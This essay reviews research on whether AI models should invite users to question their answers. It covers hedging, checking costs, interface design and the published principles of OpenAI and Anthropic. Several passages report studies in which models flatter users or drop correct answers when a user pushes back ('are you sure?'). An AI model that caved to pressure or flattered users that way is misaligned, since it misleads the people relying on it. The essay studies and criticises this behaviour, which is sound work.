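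Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence for general warnings the weakest and most mixed. One experiment they cover, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), found that a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods they read. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that this helped people spot errors in three kinds of task. It works by showing people which answers to doubt, which has little to do with politeness.

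### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach uses cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *VArify* (2026) lists delaying the answer, requiring people to make their own judgement first, and prompting them to consider risks and alternatives. In an influential experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave people AI suggestions about nutrition, some of them wrong, and found that such measures can reduce overreliance. They counted disagreements with the AI and correct decisions, but not searches or questions.

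Making a first judgement also means that any disagreement comes from the assistant. A user who has already answered "dolphins" doesn't have to start an argument when the assistant says "elephants", and can keep the first answer without saying anything. This measure should therefore help polite users, but it should help everyone else too, because having an answer of one's own is a reason to doubt a different one.

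Deciding before seeing the advice probably also leads people to reject more right answers. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who had judged first turned down most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Kıyak and colleagues' students also decided first and rarely changed their answers. These results and those in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* lack a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so they can't show how much of the resistance comes from deciding first.

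An assistant can also show users evidence and leave the verdict to them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes people checking factual claims with an AI assistant, on examples where the AI was not very confident. When the assistant showed only the evidence it had found, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly, and from 61.5% to 64.0% on claims it had misjudged. Versions that also displayed the AI's judgement raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Evidence alone seems to have helped people without this loss of accuracy, and it gave them no verdict that they might have felt impolite contradicting.

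Explanations appear to discourage people from questioning an assistant's answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Users may feel they have nothing left to ask when an assistant explains itself fully.

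### Permission or a hint that something is wrong

Users who are invited to question an assistant may conclude that a challenge will not cause offence, or that the answer is probably wrong. More checking would support the politeness claim only if it came from the first conclusion, because a warning of likely error would work just as well on a rude user.

Users mostly seem to take an assistant's hedging as a sign that it can't answer. When Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in the hedged groups why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question. Only five saw encouragement to check, one of whom wrote, "I suppose the AI wanted us to do further research". Even the explicit reminder, "Remember to verify this information", came with a reason to expect mistakes.

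The hand-washing invitation is closer to pure permission. Patients can already see whether the nurse has stopped at the sink, so they learn little about the lapse from being invited to ask. The invitation more than doubled the share of patients who said they would ask, but the Geneva trial detected little or no effect on whether they actually did.

Counting open challenges cannot separate the two explanations, because both should produce more of them. Permission should raise the share of doubts that users voice, and a hint of error should raise the number of doubts. Suppose that users also look up 40% of the answers they doubt, whatever the assistant's manner. With invented numbers:

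| Out of 100 wrong answers | Plain assistant | Assistant that gives permission | Assistant that hints at error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted by the user | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Share of doubts voiced | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Open challenges | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Outside checks | 12 | 12 | 18 |

A hint of error and permission to question both produce 18 challenges, but they differ in how much people doubt and how often they search where the assistant can't see them. The hint should also make users doubt correct answers more often, while permission should only make them more likely to voice the doubts they already have.

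A good experiment would use four versions of one assistant, all giving the same answers. Two would sound sure and two unsure, and one of each pair would add something like "you won't offend me by questioning this". The researchers would tell everyone in advance how often the assistant is right, so that people wouldn't take the invitation as a sign of errors. They would ask people how much they doubted each answer before letting them reply or search. If the invitation removes a social cost, people with equal doubts should be more likely to voice them when invited, even to the assistant that sounds sure. If it instead works as a hint that the answer may be wrong, it should mainly make people doubt more and therefore search more in private. Another version could put the invitation in a notice beside the chat, since patients worried less when a receptionist's sheet disclosed the doctor's interest.

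The researchers should also count different kinds of challenge separately. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), based on real conversations, distinguishes asking an assistant for evidence from offering it a correction, and the two are repeated in different patterns. Asking for a source threatens face less than a correction such as "no, it was dolphins". If users are holding back out of politeness, giving them permission to challenge the assistant should therefore increase corrections more than requests for evidence.

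Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 18 challenges per hundred wrong answers, researchers would need about 550 wrong answers for each version, if each answer went to a different person. Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce the number of participants needed by less than it might seem. Most of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked everything or nothing, and with people like that, researchers would learn little more from the sixth answer than from the first.

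## Whether an assistant's persona should invite scrutiny

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to choose their assistants' manner without its results. One option is to give the assistant a persona that invites scrutiny. After naming elephants, the assistant in the first example could add: "I may have the order wrong, so question me or look it up if this matters." The user who half remembered dolphins would then have an easy way to mention them.

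An invitation like this takes about four seconds to read, which is worth less than 2p to someone who values their time at £15 an hour. It gives users who feel awkward about questioning the assistant permission to do so. It could help even if the politeness claim is false, because it also tells users who didn't know that assistants can make things up. It helps least with users who trust the answer completely, since they have no doubt to voice and may skip the sentence.

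Users can already ask an assistant to invite scrutiny, but most don't. In the conversations studied for Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30% of cases. Anthropic suggests instructions such as "Tell me what you're uncertain about". Building this behavior into the persona would extend it to the people least likely to think of asking for it.

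### When a check is worth the trouble

Most answers aren't worth checking, so an invitation is useful only if it leads people to check the right ones. Suppose a user asks whether a £100 train ticket is refundable. The assistant has a 5% chance of being wrong, and reading the railway's own conditions would catch 60% of such errors. If *p* is the chance of an error, *q* the chance that a check catches it and *L* the loss it would cause, the check is worth

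$$p \times q \times L = 0.05 \times 0.60 \times £100 = £3$$

Checking is worth up to £3 of the user's time and trouble, or 12 minutes at £15 an hour. A two-minute check costs 50p, so it is clearly worthwhile. The result depends heavily on the stakes and how likely the answer is to be wrong. The figures below are invented, and every check catches 60% of errors.

| Question | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Most a check is worth |
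|---|---|---|---|
| A fact for a pub quiz | 5% | £1 | 3p |
| The train ticket | 5% | £100 | £3 |
| The train ticket, with the railway's conditions already in the chat | 0.5% | £100 | 30p |
| A tax rule the assistant is unsure about | 20% | £500 | £60 |

The two-minute check is worthwhile only in the second and fourth rows. Urging users to check all four answers would waste their time on the other two, which is a good reason to vary the invitation to check with both stakes and confidence.

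This is hard because the assistant and the user each know only some of the formula's inputs. A well-calibrated assistant, one that is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, has a better idea of *p*, but the user usually knows more about *L*. The assistant in the elephant example could not have known that its answer was going into a talk. When inviting scrutiny, an assistant could therefore state its confidence and let the user judge the stakes, for example by saying "I'm fairly sure, but look this up if you're going to present it."

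An invitation to check can be worthwhile even if very few users accept it. If it leads one extra user in a hundred to make the two-minute ticket check, the average gain is 2.5p per user, slightly more than the value of the time spent reading it. For the pub quiz, the invitation would be a net loss even if every user accepted it.

### Routine, modesty and too much doubt

People soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer. The standing warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on medical students' diagnoses, and an invitation to check, in the assistant's own words, could have just as little effect. Suppose 5 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 include an invitation, a user who accepts it finds an error at most 5% of the time and learns that checking is pointless. If only the 20 least certain answers include one and 3 of the 5 errors are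 among them, the figure rises to 15%. But the other 2 errors then come without an invitation, and users may take its absence as a guarantee that the answer is correct.

Users may also trust a modest assistant more than its accuracy warrants. People who welcome questions seem to have nothing to hide, so a user may decide that an assistant that invites checking doesn't need it. When a person invites scrutiny, that is some evidence of honesty, because a dishonest person would risk being caught. But a developer can make an inaccurate model invite checking as easily as an accurate one, so the invitation isn't evidence of accuracy. There is little evidence on whether users make this mistake. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the assistant again, which suggests that modesty doesn't always appeal to users. But those hedges expressed doubt, and a confident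 assistant that welcomes questions might make a better impression.

The opposite danger is that constant doubt leads users to reject good answers. The same experiment helps show how large this problem could be. Suppose impersonal hedges always had the effect measured there, so that people avoided 15 more of every 100 wrong answers but rejected 12 more of every 100 right ones. For an assistant that is right a share *a* of the time, hedging every answer would change the number of correct decisions per 100 by

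$$15(1-a) - 12a$$

This is a gain of 1.5 when half the answers are right, as in the experiment, but a loss of nearly 11 when 95% are right. A hedge of this kind would help only when accuracy is below about 56%. First-person hedges did less harm, but at 95% accuracy they too would reduce the number of correct decisions.

This doesn't rule out inviting scrutiny, because users can check an answer instead of merely doubting it. Someone who only doubts the answer about the train ticket may throw away good information, but reading the railway's conditions will usually lead them to keep a right answer and drop a wrong one. An invitation should therefore tell users where to look and leave out vague warnings that the answer might be unreliable.

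Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid encouraging doubt. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people to test how users react when an AI takes their side in a personal conflict. People rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than the more critical ones. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again, although they became less willing to repair the relationship. A company that judges its persona by user ratings would therefore have an incentive to make it flatter users.

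According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut unnecessary caveats that interrupted the conversation, in response to user feedback. This change could encourage or discourage scrutiny. If OpenAI removed only routine warnings, the remaining ones should stand out more.

### What happens when a user asks "are you sure?"

The most serious problem with inviting challenges is that the assistant may respond badly to them. A challenge is informative only if the model keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones. The user learns nothing by challenging a model that always apologises or one that never changes its answer.

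The table compares three imaginary assistants that each give 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, to a user who challenges every answer. In this example, an assistant that gives up a wrong answer always finds the right one.

| Assistant | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up | Share of abandoned answers that were wrong | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 61% | 39 |
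| Pliable | 25 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 5% | 500 |
| Stubborn | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | – | 50 |

If the steady assistant changes its answer when challenged, the user has good reason to think the first answer was wrong. A change from the pliable assistant is not evidence of an error, and a user who accepted all its changes would end up with ten times as many errors.

Even a small tendency to give way can make challenges harmful. Let *r* be the chance that a challenge makes the assistant drop a right answer. If the user accepts whatever the assistant settles on, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the value of a challenge is

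$$p\,q\,L - (1-p)\,r\,L$$

In the train ticket example, the first term is again £3. If *r* is 5%, the second is 0.95 × 0.05 × £100 = £4.75, so asking "are you sure?" leaves the user £1.75 worse off on average, even before counting their time. The break-even value of *r* is about 3.2%, and it falls to 0.6% if the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time. The more accurate the model, the lower *r* must be for routine challenges to help.

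Early chatbots often changed their answers when challenged. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues responded to models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

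*SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tested 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medicine. When users objected to an answer, the models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Objections that included citations were the most likely to make the models give up right answers. Both percentages are shares of all cases, so they depend on how often the models were wrong at first. On everyday questions, the models would start with many more right answers that they could give up.

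Newer models are better, but they can still give way under repeated pressure. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots repeated obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, after users pushed them enough. Tianyu Jiang, one of the researchers, said that models refuse at first, but "you push a few turns and the models change". The university said that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

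OpenAI's own targeted tests also found fewer sycophantic replies from GPT-5 (under 6%) than from GPT-4o (14.5%), according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In actual use, excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers.

The 27.4% rate that *FIGS* found in GPT-6-Astra doesn't mean the newer model is worse, because *FIGS* used a different test and deliberately put models under pressure. None of these figures gives *r*, since a model can flatter users without changing a factual answer. To measure *r*, researchers would have to ask current models ordinary questions, challenge every answer in the same neutral words, and report the results for right and wrong answers separately. Without those results, developers can't be confident that inviting users to ask "are you sure?" would reduce errors.

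The wording of the challenge matters too. TWiT describes an informal test of GPT-6 in which the presenter Mikah Sargent asked for the capital of Australia and then challenged the answer three times. He first asked "Are you sure?", which gave the model no new information. He then said "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney", which gave it a rival answer. Finally, he said that he was getting frustrated and that the model should admit he was right. This last challenge should have no effect on a well-behaved model, because a user's frustration isn't evidence about which city is the capital.

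So an invitation would work better if it encouraged questions that the assistant can't answer by agreeing. An assistant that tends to agree can say yes to "wasn't it dolphins?", but if the user asks which studies tested each animal and when, it has to name studies and dates. Researchers reported in 2001 that bottlenose dolphins recognised themselves in mirrors, and in 2006 that elephants did, and anyone can look those studies up. The assistant might invent a study, but an invented study is easier to expose than an unsupported "yes, I'm sure".

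Developers also need to train the persona to disagree kindly when a user wrongly challenges an answer. Amanda Askell, a lead author of the document that sets out Claude's values, made a similar point about flattery in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), saying that telling people something hard to hear can be "a way of exemplifying care for the person". An assistant that welcomes a challenge and then calmly explains why its answer is correct is more useful than one that thanks the user for a mistaken correction.

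### Changing the character or the screen around it

Developers have at least four ways to encourage scrutiny, and only two of them involve the persona.

Designers could make the assistant less human-like, so that challenging it seems less rude. This should help if politeness is the problem, but an assistant with a plain manner can still mislead users by telling them they are right. In one of their two experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the AI's answers sounded human or machine-like, and flattery had its effects in both styles.

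Designers could keep an assistant's warm manner and have it explicitly invite users to question it. Users would keep a style they like, but the invitation would come from the same character whose feelings they are trying to spare. They might doubt that it was sincere, as guests might doubt a host who insists on honesty about the food and is hurt by it. Patients invited to remind nurses about hand-washing may have had a similar doubt. The assistant would have to show that the invitation was sincere by responding well the first time someone questioned it.

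Users also have some control over the persona. ChatGPT has settings for base style, warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's release notes. Someone who chooses a breezy, talkative style may remove the reserve that was meant to encourage scrutiny, so developers can't assume that every user will get the persona they designed.

The third option is for the interface to show sources. A user can open one without telling the assistant, so they needn't worry about offending it. However, users open few of the references that ChatGPT gives them. Showing the relevant passage next to the answer would make checking much quicker. If it cut the time to check the train ticket from two minutes to 12 seconds, the cost would fall from 50p to 5p, and a check would be worthwhile for any loss above about £1.70, rather than £17. The developer must make sure that the passage supports the answer, because an irrelevant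 source can reassure someone who doesn't read it.

The fourth is a separate system that checks each answer and flags the doubtful ones. If it caught 30 of the 50 wrong answers in the table and wrongly flagged 19 of the 950 right ones, it would be as informative as the steady assistant, and the user wouldn't have to challenge anything. It would be much less useful if it and the assistant had learned from the same mistaken web page, because it would then miss the error. Users may also treat an unflagged answer as proven and stop checking.

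| Design | Helps if politeness is the obstacle | Helps if trust or effort is the obstacle | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less human-like manner | Probably | Little | Flattery survives in a plain style |
| Warm manner with permission | Yes, if users believe it | A little, as a reminder | The assistant gives up right answers |
| Sources beside the answer | Yes, the check is private | Yes, if the passage is quick to read | People don't read them |
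| Separate checker | Yes, no challenge is needed | Yes | It shares the assistant's errors |

For factual questions, sources and separate checkers seem more worthwhile than a new persona, because they should help regardless of why users aren't checking. They also avoid a conversation in which the assistant might abandon a correct answer. But they help less when a user wants advice on a difficult letter or a plan for the week, because there may be no source to show. Users then depend more on how the assistant handles disagreement.

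### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), GPT should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An August revision had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

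日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a new principle in the Spec that also concerns independence: GPT should strengthen users' ability to understand their situation, make decisions and act. It should support their relationships with other people without replacing them. But OpenAI doesn't want GPT to answer a request for help with an unsolicited lecture. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), GPT should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately", while leaving the decision to the user.

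The closest thing to an invitation to check the assistant concerns its actions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, GPT should state its assumption or ask. For example, if a supplier's bank details have changed, an agent that pays invoices automatically should stop and ask. The question is worth the interruption because a changed account number is a common sign of fraud and the payment may be hard to recover. But the user only has to confirm a payment, which doesn't require doubting an answer.

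An older version of the Spec, from October 2025, went further on advice. OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to add a short disclaimer or recommend a licensed professional on sensitive legal, medical and financial questions. It also noted that ChatGPT's general reminder to check important facts is separate from the model's responses. OpenAI thus put the general reminder in the interface and reserved more specific warnings for answers where mistakes do more harm.

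Published accounts of the October 2026 Spec don't mention any general instruction to invite users to question or verify answers. GPT is supposed to accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, but that principle concerns correction by the people responsible for overseeing it, not by users. The Spec deliberately leaves most of GPT's style and personality open, so developers who build on GPT could add such an invitation.

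In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be honest. Mowshowitz points out in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that this includes being calibrated, so Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. It also considers needless caveats a fault.

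The constitution also doesn't appear to call for constant invitations to check the assistant. Both companies seem to want doubt in proportion to the evidence, which fits occasional invitations better than constant ones. A persona could follow either document closely and still never tell users they are welcome to disagree.

These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic found in research quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026 that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Inviting users to look something up helps little there, because no web page can settle whether a user was unfair to their sister. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering models were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the assistant could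 instead suggest asking the sister, or a friend who knows them both.
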